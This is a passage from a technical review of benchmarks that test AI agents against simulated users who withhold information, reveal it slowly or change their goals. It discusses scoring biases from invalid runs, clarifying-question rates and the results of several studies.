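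Finally, people should check a sample of the runs. Xie and colleagues gave two annotators 150 failed runs that the automatic judges had accepted, and hid the judges' verdicts and the scores. The annotators agreed on 145 of the 150. After a third person resolved the disagreements, 148 runs counted as valid, and the annotators identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143 of these. This is good evidence that the accepted failures were mostly real. But the sample contained no rejected runs, so it cannot show how many valid runs the judges rejected. A better sample would include both accepted and rejected runs, and successes as well as failures.

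### Why removing invalid runs can bias the score

Evaluators usually discard invalid runs or repeat them until they get a valid one. Both methods assume that the invalid runs would have turned out like the valid ones if the simulated user had behaved correctly. That is doubtful, because the simulated user has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation, and conversations tend to be long when the task is hard or the agent is struggling.

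Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times. In half the runs it works efficiently and succeeds after a short conversation, and in the other half it gets lost and fails after a long one. With a faultless user, its success rate would be 50%. Suppose the simulated user makes a critical error in 10% of the short conversations and 40% of the long ones. Discarding the conversations with errors leaves 45 short and 30 long ones, so the measured success rate is 45/75, or 60%. The rate rises by 10 points because the discarded runs are mostly ones the agent would have failed anyway.

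Regenerating the invalid runs doesn't help with this, because each new run has the same chances as before and the success rate among valid runs still settles at 60%. Regeneration does keep the number of valid runs per task equal, whereas discarding invalid runs gives less weight to tasks that often produce them, unless the evaluator averages within each task first. Even then, a task whose runs are all invalid drops out.

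Both methods can also soften the difficult behaviour. If mostly the angriest customers hang up too soon, the valid runs will mainly involve calmer ones, and the evaluator will test the agent against milder users than intended.

Xie and colleagues tested how much discarding invalid runs mattered in four airline comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the agent. When they kept only tasks in which all three runs were valid with both the default and the difficult user, the drops between the two users changed by at most 0.5 points. But at least 49 of the 50 tasks qualified in each comparison, so there was almost nothing to discard. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much discarding would matter in a test where a quarter of the runs are invalid.

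### How 28% invalid runs could change a result

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs with a cooperative user and 60 of 100 with an impatient one. An audit finds that 28 of the impatient user's runs are invalid. Assume for now that all the cooperative user's runs are valid.

By strict definition, a run with a task-critical error cannot succeed. In practice, a judge may flag a contradiction or a turn-taking error that the agent then overcomes, so some of the 28 may be successes. The estimate depends on how many succeeded and on what would have happened if the user had behaved correctly.

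| Assumption about the 28 invalid runs | Calculation | Success rate with the impatient user | Change from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failed, and the agent would have failed them anyway | 60/100 | 60.0% | −20.0 points |
| All failed, and the evaluator discards them | 60/72 | 83.3% | +3.3 points |
| All failed, but the agent would have succeeded in every one with a correct user | 88/100 | 88.0% | +8.0 points |
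| 17 succeeded, about the same share as in the other runs, and the evaluator discards all 28 | 43/72 | 59.7% | −20.3 points |
| All succeeded, for example because the user made the task easier, and the evaluator discards them | 32/72 | 44.4% | −35.6 points |

The same audit result could therefore mean that impatience badly disrupts the agent or that it has no effect at all. The evaluator can narrow this range of possible effects by counting how many of the invalid runs succeeded. Xie and colleagues don't report this count for the 244 conversations they flagged in τ-Trait, so their audit casts doubt on the benchmark's scores but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

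The cooperative user's runs need the same audit. If 12 of those 100 runs were also invalid, as in τ²-Bench's shop domain, and all 12 failed, the cooperative success rate among valid runs would be 80/88, or 90.9%. The impatient user's rate of 83.3% in the second row would then be a drop of 7.6 points, whereas auditing only the impatient user's runs showed a small gain. An evaluator should therefore publish both users' success rates before and after exclusions, and how many of the invalid runs succeeded and failed.

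## Users who withhold information

Customers withhold information in different ways, and each requires something different of the agent.

| What the user does | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when asked | Notice that a fact is missing and ask for it | The user gives a budget only when the agent asks about price |
| Answers only a precise question | Look up the possible answers and ask about a specific one | The user confirms a colleague's name but doesn't suggest one |
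| Gives part of the answer and waits | Check whether the answer is complete and ask again | Yusuf Rossi describes the keyboard but not the thermostat |
| Cannot supply the fact | Find it elsewhere, or stop | "I'm not sure about that" |

A careful agent can still succeed with the first three kinds of user. When the user doesn't know the fact, the task is valid only if the agent can look it up in its records or the correct outcome is to change nothing.

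### Rules for releasing a fact

To make a simulated user withhold information consistently, an evaluator needs rules for what the user reveals and when. For example, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents VagueBench, a benchmark of vague questions made by removing information from complete questions that people asked a commercial AI assistant, so the researchers know exactly which facts are missing.

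In one case the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room. His opening message is only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulator's prompt lists five hidden facts (that he wants recommendations, the area, the occasion, the budget and the private room), each with trigger words and a reply. Five rules govern what he says next:

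1. If a question matches a hidden fact, the user reveals it. "Which area would you like to dine in?" gets the answer "near University Avenue in downtown Palo Alto".
2. If a question matches nothing, he gives an evasive reply such as "I haven't decided yet".
3. He never volunteers a fact. "Any requirements for your meal?" counts as a question about the occasion, so he mentions the business dinner but not the budget or the private room.
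4. He reveals each fact once. If the agent asks again, he repeats it or says he has already mentioned it, and the agent gets no further credit.
5. If one question covers several facts, he reveals them all.

GLM-5.1, the model that plays the user, matches questions to facts by meaning, so "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" counts as a question about the budget even if it contains none of the trigger words.

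These rules produce a user who answers when asked, and small changes to them produce the other types. For a user who answers only precise questions, the evaluator narrows what counts as a match. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the user forgot to invite one colleague to a company celebration. Several colleagues didn't get the email, and the simulated user can only confirm or reject a name the agent proposes. For a user who gives partial answers, the evaluator can drop the fifth rule, or split a fact in two and release the second half only after a follow-up question.

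A simulated user who doesn't know a fact should say "I don't know". VagueBench's evasive replies include "no particular preference", which is risky if GLM-5.1 fails to recognise a question about the budget. The user would then deny having a limit that he does have, and it would be hard to blame the agent for exceeding it. A simulator that leaks facts early makes the opposite mistake, because the user is then no longer withholding them.

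### When the facts arrive in pieces

Some users eventually disclose everything without being asked, but spread it over several messages. The best-known study of this, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), covers models that are now old. It compared giving a model a complete task in one prompt with revealing the same task piece by piece. *MAIGO* (2026) describes the piece-by-piece protocol: a language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, while another component recognised when the assistant was attempting an answer and extracted that answer for an automatic checker.

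Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, a blog summary of the study, lists GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 among the models. It reports that the models' aptitude fell by only about 15%, while their unreliability rose by 112%. Over ten runs of the same task, the best and worst results were about 50 points apart.

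*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists the typical faults that Laban and colleagues observed: answering too early, making unsupported assumptions and relying on previous replies. These faults can reinforce each other. A model that answers after receiving two of five pieces of information has to guess the other three, and its later replies can build on those guesses, which stay in the conversation.

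*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) compared giving models all the pieces of a task in a single prompt with giving them one at a time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-prompt performance when the pieces arrived one at a time. Both versions used the same pieces, so the drop can't be explained by less clear wording, and the timing itself matters a great deal. Newer models may do better, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes the gap as "largely closeable" through training.

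Slow disclosure also seems to matter when agents use tools. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had agents plan trips to American national parks by searching a database of hotels, flights and permits. The simulated user had firm requirements, such as a maximum budget, and a goal, such as the lowest price. Before each turn, a program updated the user's prompt to say whether to reveal another requirement. The agent succeeded if its final plan was among the best 5% of all plans that met the requirements. A late requirement can rule out options the agent has already chosen and force it to search again.

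Qin and colleagues grouped the conversations by how many turns the user took to reveal everything. Agents using both closed and open models found one of the best plans less often when the user took more turns. However, a trip with more requirements usually takes longer to describe and is also harder to plan, so slow disclosure may not have caused all of the decline. Testing the same trip with a fast and a slow user would help separate the two effects. Human annotators also found that 4.0% of 198 simulated user messages did not follow the instructions on what to reveal.

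### When the agent has to ask

If a user discloses facts in pieces, an agent will eventually hear everything by waiting, but if a user answers only when asked, the agent has to realise that something is missing. Chatbots rarely do this by default. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models vague queries from VagueBench, and none asked a question in more than 11% of cases. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest queries and 1.6% of those that left only the user's aim unclear. Two human annotators thought at least 96% of such queries called for a question, although they had also seen the complete versions, which makes gaps easier to spot.

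Chen and colleagues studied agents that act on the user's behalf in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. They took tasks that an agent could solve alone and changed them so that it had to consult the user. For example, an instruction to return a particular Nike shirt became "return the shirt I bought last week", and the order history contained several shirts. Some other requests were impossible as stated, such as when the size was out of stock. In other tasks, the user wanted to approve a step before the agent took it.

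The user's knowledge is a list of questions and answers. Before replying, the simulator must identify which entry matches the agent's question. If no entry matches, the user tells the agent to decide for itself, ask something else or give more details. The researchers reviewed 312 replies and found only four wrong. They also ran a reference solution for each task to confirm that an agent with the right answers could complete it.

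The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 48.6% of the 516 tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a GPT-5.5 agent under three conditions to find out how much of the difficulty came from having to ask.

| Condition | All tasks | Ambiguous requests only |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the missing facts from the start | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| The user answers when asked | 41.8% | 38.2% |
| The user refuses to answer | 12.8% | 24.5% |

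This is the clearest evidence that withholding lowers success, because the agent and the tasks stay the same. But the 36-point gap between the first two rows is probably somewhat too large, because when the user could answer, a run counted as a success only if the agent had asked every necessary question. An agent that guessed correctly instead of asking therefore failed in that condition, although a correct guess counted as a success in the other two.

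Guessing works fairly often when there are few options, such as two saved notes about workouts. This may explain why the agent completed 24.5% of the ambiguous requests when the user told it nothing. But each request came in three versions, and the agent completed all three in only 2.9% of cases. A single run can therefore overstate an agent's ability, because the agent may have guessed correctly by luck.

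*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested a much wider range of tools, with 2,620 conversations that each begin with a vague request. In one, the user asks when a big upcoming game he has heard about takes place. He has in mind the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October, and the simulator includes these facts in his replies as the agent asks questions. After the agent answers his first request, he makes two more that build on the conversation.

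Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the nine agents, resolving 69.6% of individual requests and all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. Every agent scored higher on the vague opening request than on either follow-up. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of opening requests, compared with 65.4% and 68.6% of the follow-ups. Withheld facts were therefore not the only difficulty, and perhaps not the main one. The comparison is weak, however, because the language model judging success was given only the tool results from the current request, so an agent that correctly reused an earlier result could look as if it had made the answer up.

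ToolTurns also has no version in which the user states everything at the start, so its scores can't be used to measure how much withholding information reduced performance. The results do show that a model can handle questions well but be worse than others at solving the task. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-highest rating for adaptability, which covers clarifications and incomplete requests, but the lowest success rate on the opening request (57.6%).

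### How a run goes wrong

Chen and colleagues describe five common mistakes, and one of their tasks can illustrate them. A user is going on holiday this week and wants a phone alarm five days before his flight. If the flight leaves in the morning, the agent should check whether he needs several alarms. His email contains two flights, and the alarm time has already passed. If the agent asks the right questions, it learns that he means the flight to Toronto, that the label should be "Flight to Toronto", and that he wants three alarms, starting two hours before departure and five minutes apart.

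The agent may not notice the gap, for example if it opens the first flight confirmation it finds and never sees the second. Or it may notice the problem and invent a solution, such as moving the alarm to the day before the flight because five days before is no longer possible.

An agent that asks for missing information may word the question badly. "There is a problem with the alarm, what should I do?" leaves out the two flights and the time, so the user can't give a useful answer. If the agent asks several questions in one message, it may apply an answer to the wrong one, for example by setting three alarms for both flights. It may also forget an earlier requirement when it acts on the latest answer, for example by setting three alarms at the right time but with the old label.

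Chen and colleagues do not count these mistakes, but their scores can be used to roughly separate failures where the agent asked the necessary question from those where it didn't. Each ambiguous or impossible request requires exactly one question, and they report how often the agent asked it. Subtracting the success rate from that figure gives the share of tasks in which the agent asked and still failed.

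| Agent and type of request | Did not ask the necessary question | Asked, but failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ambiguous | 49.0% | 12.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ambiguous | 38.2% | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5, impossible | 19.6% | 18.6% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, impossible | 18.6% | 19.6% | 61.8% |

When requests were ambiguous, more than three quarters of the failures happened before the agent had asked the necessary question. The first column combines agents that did not notice the missing information, invented an answer or asked too vaguely for the simulator to recognise the question. These agents had been told to ask for help instead of making assumptions, so a missing instruction does not explain the failures.

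Agents asked the user questions far more often when the request was impossible. An out-of-stock item or an error message forces the agent to reconsider, but when there are two similar shirts, it can return either one without seeing any sign of a problem. Missing information is probably most dangerous when the agent's tools still work without it.

GPT-5.5 failed about 25% of the time after asking about an ambiguous request, compared with 17% when it had the facts from the start. Using the answer therefore seems to cause much less trouble than recognising the need to ask. The comparison is approximate, because the tasks in which the agent asked may have been easier. Tasks that require several questions also give the agent more chances to mix up or forget the answers. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 35.7% on tasks that combined two or three kinds of problem.

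### Reluctant users, and cases where little is lost

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a complete instruction with a faulty one, first without letting the agent ask questions and then with questions allowed. The fault closest to withholding is a parameter fault, which affects a value the tool needs, such as a date or a file name. On operating-system and database tasks, parameter faults lowered the success of seven models by an average of 49.9% relative to the complete instruction. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from 84.8% to 46.3%.

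Some of these faults changed a value or added distracting information instead of leaving a value out. An agent has little reason to question a plausible but wrong date, so missing facts may not explain the whole drop.

When the agents could ask questions, they recovered part of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 46.3% to 68.7%. Six of the models recovered between 36% and 58% of the lost points. This range excludes GPT-5.2 because Bao and colleagues report two very different starting scores for it, 46.3% and 22.0%.

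The effect was much smaller on tasks that used external services through an API. Parameter faults lowered success by 20.0% on average, but by only 2.3% for Qwen3 (68.6% to 67.0%) and 2.7% for GPT-OSS-120B (41.9% to 40.8%). It is too early to call either model robust, because the scores are evidently too noisy for a drop of one or two points to mean much. On the same tasks, both models scored several points higher when the researchers made the instruction ambiguous, which should not make a task easier.

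Letting the agents ask questions made results worse on the service tasks. Bao and colleagues found that some agents began writing tool calls in the wrong format after switching to conversation. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up when they should have tried again.

The user's manner also affected success. The simulator played five personas, including a "rational" user who gives precise answers and an "avoidant" one who hesitates to give details. The average success rate was 67.3% with the rational user and 56.6% with the avoidant one, but the gap ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21 points for Qwen3. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, the hardest user was a "dependent" one who answers questions with "What do you think would work best here?" That reply doesn't give the agent the fact it needs, and the agent may take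 it as permission to guess.

Withholding may also do little harm when the agent clearly needs the missing fact. In *UserProxyBench*, early disclosure did not raise GPT-5.5's average pass rate. Many of the benchmark's tasks involve facts such as a phone number, which the agent needs to find the account and will probably ask for. NCUser's cut-off messages are a different problem, because the agent can usually see that the text is incomplete.

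### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asks about everything would avoid most of these failures, but it would also annoy its users. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the chance that a guess is wrong (p), the cost of the error (L) and the cost of asking (c). If the user will give the right answer, the agent should ask when

p × L > c.

In the Rossi case, the agent can ask, "Is that everything you want to exchange?" before using the exchange tool. To use invented figures, suppose 20 in 100 customers have a second item they haven't mentioned. If the agent misses one, a human colleague has to sort out the order, which costs $8. Each question takes customer time and patience worth $0.50. Asking all 100 customers costs $50 and saves 20 × $8 = $160, so the agent should ask. If only 5 in 100 had a second item, asking would cost $50 but save only $40, so the agent should go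 ahead without asking. The break-even point is $0.50/$8, or about 6 customers in 100.

Questions are less valuable when users withhold information. If only half of the customers with a second item mention it when asked, the question saves $80 instead of $160, which is still more than it costs to ask. A more precise question, such as "Do you also want to exchange the thermostat in this order?", might get the other half to answer.

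If the user cannot supply the missing fact, asking does not help, and the agent has to choose between guessing and handing over the case. Suppose a handover costs $5 and a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess costs $8, the expected loss from guessing is $1.60, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess wastes a $100 non-refundable ticket, the expected loss is $20, so the agent should hand over the case. The agents in Bao and colleagues' test were far less cautious than this. In operating-system and database tasks that involved high-risk tools, they avoided using such a tool before asking or refusing in only about 29% of cases with parameter faults.

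A benchmark also has to count unnecessary questions, or an agent can do well by always asking. AppWorld-UL's main score does not penalise them, although Chen and colleagues report them separately. Zhang and colleagues tested for them by including complete queries. When a prompt encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions, it asked questions on 47.2% of the vaguest queries, up from 2.0%, but also on 42.8% of the complete ones, up from 1.6%. The prompt made the model ask more often without making it much better at recognising when something was missing, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues also trained it to decide when and what to ask.

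## Users who change their goals

When a user reveals a withheld fact, the agent only has to add it to what it already knows, but when a user changes the goal, the agent also has to discard information that is now wrong. Researchers distinguish four kinds of goal change, under various names.

| Change | What the user does | Also called | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds a requirement | Refinement | "The hotel needs parking too" |
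| Revision | Changes the value of a requirement | Substitution | A restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York |
| Retraction | Withdraws a requirement | Deletion, relaxation | "I don't need parking after all" |
| Replacement | Gives up the task for another one | Function switch, pivot | "In that case just cancel it" |

To the agent, an addition looks the same as a withheld fact that arrives late. The other three make an earlier instruction obsolete.

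A simulated user can announce a change of goal or make it silently. After a silent change, the user's answers reflect the new goal, but he never says it has changed. The agent finds out only if it asks again or the user rejects its proposal.

The difficulty of handling a goal change also depends on when it happens. If the agent has only searched and talked, it can make a new plan. If it has already changed a record, it has to work out which of its actions depended on the old goal, check which of those the tools and the operator's policy allow it to reverse, and reverse them before starting on the new goal. Some actions can't be reversed, such as the one-time exchange in the Yusuf Rossi case.

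### How a dropped requirement affects the result

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for cases where parts of a request still influence the agent's final answer or action after the user has dropped them.

A customer wants a hotel in Boston from 12 to 14 May, with parking, for at most $200 a night. The agent searches with these filters and finds three hotels, the cheapest at $180. The customer then says she is coming by train and doesn't need parking. She also changes her dates to 13 to 15 May, then asks the agent to book the cheapest room. The agent checks the new dates at the three hotels it already found and books the one at $180. It should have searched again without the parking filter, which would have turned up a hotel at $130.

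The agent may have understood every message and even confirmed that parking was no longer necessary, but it mistakenly kept using a list it had made when parking was still a requirement. Shortening the conversation history doesn't necessarily prevent this. Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out that a summary can preserve a conclusion that depends on an outdated requirement, because nothing about the conclusion looks wrong.

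If the cheapest hotel in Boston had also had a car park, the agent would have booked the right room despite its mistake. The IntentFlux benchmark therefore includes a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grader's verdict.

Even so, a failure after a change of goal doesn't prove that an old requirement caused it. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that agents often dropped deleted requirements. In tool-calling tasks, a common mistake after a revision was to put the new value in the wrong field of the call.

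### Measuring how quickly an agent adapts

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark for users who change their goals. It runs on τ²-Bench's software and has 315 tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 for a shop. The researchers also report 2,835 task sequences, which would match three models attempting every task three times.

Each task has an ordered list of goals. A bank customer might first prove his identity, then review his transactions and finally dispute one of them. The simulated user moves to the next goal after four messages about the same goal, after a helpful answer, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. He often announces the change. The five personas are a polite customer who wants every step explained, a distracted one, an impatient businessperson, a curious learner and a suspicious customer who demands proof.

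The benchmark has four metrics.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task success rate | 0.25 × communication + 0.45 × correct actions + 0.30 × required behaviour, including policy |
| Tool use efficiency | 0.6 × share of tool calls that run successfully + 0.4 × share with valid parameters |
| Tool call redundancy | Share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or exceed two calls to the same function in a batch |
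| Goal-shift recovery time | Turns from the change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first calls a relevant tool, and achieves the goal |

The success rate therefore gives partial credit, unlike τ-bench's pass-or-fail score. Recovery time is reported as three numbers, which count the turns from the goal change until the agent acknowledges it, calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the user changes the goal at turn 10 and the agent reaches these steps at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

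Rana and colleagues count a change as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the user to a human, even if the agent doesn't complete the new goal. The change in the Boston example could therefore count as recovered, although the agent booked the wrong hotel.

A higher recovery rate did not always come with a higher task success rate. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but GPT-4o's task success rate was lower (59.5% against 69.9%). Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on both measures, with a recovery rate of 48.6% and a task success rate of 40.0%. On new shop tasks, GPT-4o repeatedly looked up the same records, and its redundancy rate was 89.1%.

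These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark is also a weak test of whether agents discard old information, because many changes just move to the next goal on the list. For example, when a customer reviews his account and then disputes a transaction, the information from the review is still correct.

### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

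In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested web agents whose users interrupt them mid-task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 existing tasks on five sites, including an online shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an opening request and an interruption that together mean the same as the original request. The researchers checked that an agent given only the opening request would arrive at a different answer.

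The agent first carries out the opening request alone. The researchers then replay this run up to 60% of its length, insert the interruption and let the agent continue.

When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73 tasks, up from 22, and Mistral Large 3 completed 36, up from 14. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. When the opening request contained a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without the correction, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks after receiving it. Withdrawing a requirement made less difference, because uninterrupted agents succeeded more often in those tasks than in the others.

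These figures show that agents make use of an update, but not whether interruptions harm them. The uninterrupted agent is never told the final goal it is scored against, so its result is a lower bound. To measure how much receiving the update late hurts performance, the researchers would also have to give the agent the complete request at the start. The original wording of each task would be enough for this.

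Zou and colleagues also measured how much extra work an addition caused. The average number of actions barely changed, with differences ranging from 1.0 fewer to 0.8 more depending on the model. But the models wrote more, from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's increase was largest, at 2,624 tokens, in tasks it failed both with and without the interruption.

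### Which changes do the most harm

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes the missing comparison. The researchers end each conversation with a task from an existing benchmark, and a program works backwards from it to generate goals the user might have had earlier. If the original task is to book a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user may first ask for one in New York, or may first ask to find a restaurant and then to book it. Because the final request is always the original one, the researchers can score the answer with the benchmark's own checker and compare it with the answer to the same request given all at once.

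The study tested nine models on school mathematics, database queries, web search and programming. Each conversation had seven user messages and six changes: the user twice revealed another detail, twice revised one and twice switched to a different task.

In mathematics, all nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their original score. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The losses varied far more in the other areas. On database queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75% to 72%, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 76% to 53%.

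In programming, GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, while GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero. Several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per user message before they finished, mostly by searching the code, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that an agent misunderstood the new goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200 calls because they reached the lower limit more often, so the comparison between models isn't quite fair.

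Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The table gives GPT-5.5's success rates. The three middle rows each involve two changes and three user messages.

| What the user does | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the complete request at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
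| Revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three (seven messages) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revising a detail did little harm, and the four-point gain in programming amounts to only two of the 50 tasks. When the user switched tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 11.5 points in mathematics and 15 on database queries, and GPT-5.1 lost 11 and 13. In web search, however, GPT-5.5 scored lowest when the user revealed details gradually, even lower than when the user did all three. This suggests that differences of this size are partly noise in a test of 100 questions.

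To test whether models lose track of the goal, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each message in the mathematics conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions, but only 82% in those with two switches. In another test, restating the full current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn raised its score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received a single complete request. Losing track of the goal therefore explains much of the loss, but the rest occurs even when the agent is given the current goal.

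### What happens as dropped requirements accumulate

IntentFlux varies the amount of obsolete information in a conversation by changing how many values the user replaces and how many requirements the user withdraws. Zhang, Cao and colleagues made easy, medium and hard versions of 627 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, text writing and tool calling. The hard versions have an average of 2.24 replaced values and 2.50 withdrawn requirements, compared with 0.95 and 0.61 in the easy versions.

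Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 in the easy version to 0.419 in the medium version and 0.384 in the hard version. Its score fell most on one set of programming problems, from 0.582 to 0.273, but rose slightly on tool-calling tasks, from 0.657 to 0.705.

The researchers then tested eight models on 125 tasks, giving the same final request either all at once or over a conversation in which it changed. With the complete request, the models earned full credit on 58% to 64% of the tasks. In the hard version of the changing conversation, that share fell to 18% to 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 59.2% to 18.4% and GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 22.4%.

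The scores for complete requests look low because full credit is nearly impossible on 42 of the tasks, which involve describing a table or summarising documents and are graded on a continuous scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full credit on none of these. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks when it received the complete request and 33 in the hard version, so the effect is larger on tasks with a clear right answer than across all tasks.

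### Separating a changed goal from a longer conversation

As the number of dropped requirements grew, the average conversation lengthened from 13 turns in the easy version to 37 in the hard one. Models may do worse in long conversations even if the user never changes his mind. To check this, Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a third type of conversation, in which the user states the final request in the first message and then repeatedly confirms that nothing has changed. These conversations have as many turns as those where the user changes the request, and the user writes about as much.

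| Type of task | Complete request, one message | Fixed goal, long conversation | Changing goal, equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Mathematics | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Database queries | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Tool calls | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| All 125 tasks, including text writing | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

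Scores fell by a total of 0.309 points when the goal changed during the conversation. Only 0.044 points of that drop, about 14%, also appeared when the goal stayed fixed. Mathematics was the exception, since the long conversation accounted for the entire drop there. Changing goals also affected tool-calling tasks. Their scores were well below the score for a complete request, though they didn't fall further as changes accumulated.

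The exact share is uncertain, because some of the groups contain only ten tasks and Qwen3.5-122B's scores vary between experiments. Its mean score at medium difficulty, for example, is 0.367 in one experiment and 0.240 in another. But if the true score with a changing goal were below 0.469, conversation length would explain even less of the loss.

A second experiment supports this. On 100 tool-use tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 with a fixed goal and 0.594 when the goal changed. When the user restated the whole final request at the end, it scored 0.720, although the conversation contained the same kinds of change. It earned full credit on 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the scores differed only in partial credit. Evaluators should make sure that the simulated user doesn't summarize the request before the agent acts, since a summary can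 hide the agent's difficulty with changing goals.

The fixed-goal conversation rules out length as the main cause, but in it the agent receives every requirement in the first message, while in the changing conversation it receives some of them later. Part of the remaining loss could therefore come from gradual disclosure, which lowers scores even when no requirement becomes obsolete.

The experiment by Tack and colleagues partly controls for length, because its conversations with only revelations, only revisions or only switches all have three user messages. Revising details did no more harm than revealing them gradually, but switching tasks did more harm in mathematics and on database queries. But the experiment has no long conversation with a fixed goal, so it can't show how much of the loss in the seven-message conversations comes from length. AgentChangeBench and InterruptBench don't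 control for length at all.

Revisions did little harm in Tack and colleagues' study but were a large part of a very harmful mixture in IntentFlux. The amount of change may explain the difference. Tack and colleagues made two revisions in three short messages, whereas an IntentFlux conversation can combine several replaced and withdrawn requirements over dozens of turns. The studies also used different models. On this evidence, a single correction is usually harmless for a strong model, while a task switch or a long series of corrections is not.

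### Silent changes and limited patience

In most of these tests, the user tells the agent about each change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the user doesn't mention. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, extends the work by Bao and colleagues on faulty instructions, so the opening request already omits or misstates something. The tasks come from WebShop, an online shopping test, and from the shop and airline parts of τ²-Bench.

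The user also has limited patience, which forces the agent to choose its questions carefully. The budget follows the rule

b(t+1) = b(t) − c(a(t)),

where b(t) is the patience left at turn t and c(a(t)) is the cost of the agent's action. A question costs 2, a proposal that the user rejects costs 4 and a malformed message costs 1. Searching or using other tools costs nothing, because it doesn't bother the user. A "rational" user starts with 10 points, a "dependent" one with 12 and a "spontaneous" one with 7.

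The following run applies these rules to one of the researchers' shopping tasks. A rational user wants black jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20 but hasn't mentioned the size.

| The agent's action | What happens | Cost | Patience left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the shop | It finds several black jeans | 0 | 10 |
| Asks for the size | The user answers, then decides that she wants grey jeans but doesn't say so | 2 | 8 |
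| Proposes a black pair | The user rejects it | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about the colour | The user says she wants grey | 2 | 2 |
| Searches again | It finds a grey pair | 0 | 2 |
| Proposes the grey pair | The user accepts | 0 | 2 |

The last proposal was the agent's only remaining chance, because it had 2 points left in its patience budget and another rejection would have taken more than that. If the agent had proposed another black pair after the first rejection, the budget would have fallen to 0, and it would have had to submit a final answer without learning about the new colour. If it had checked that black was still right before making its first proposal, it would have used 2 points instead of 4.

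A user's goal can change once their patience falls to a set level, and the probability of the change is then 60%. A rational user's goal can change from the start. A question from the agent can also prompt the user to reconsider, but the number of possible changes is fixed in advance, so asking more questions doesn't increase that number.

Questions helped considerably. The table shows GPT-5.5's average score in runs where a change of goal altered the correct answer.

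| Tasks | Agent cannot ask | Agent may ask |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 36.0% | 43.7% |
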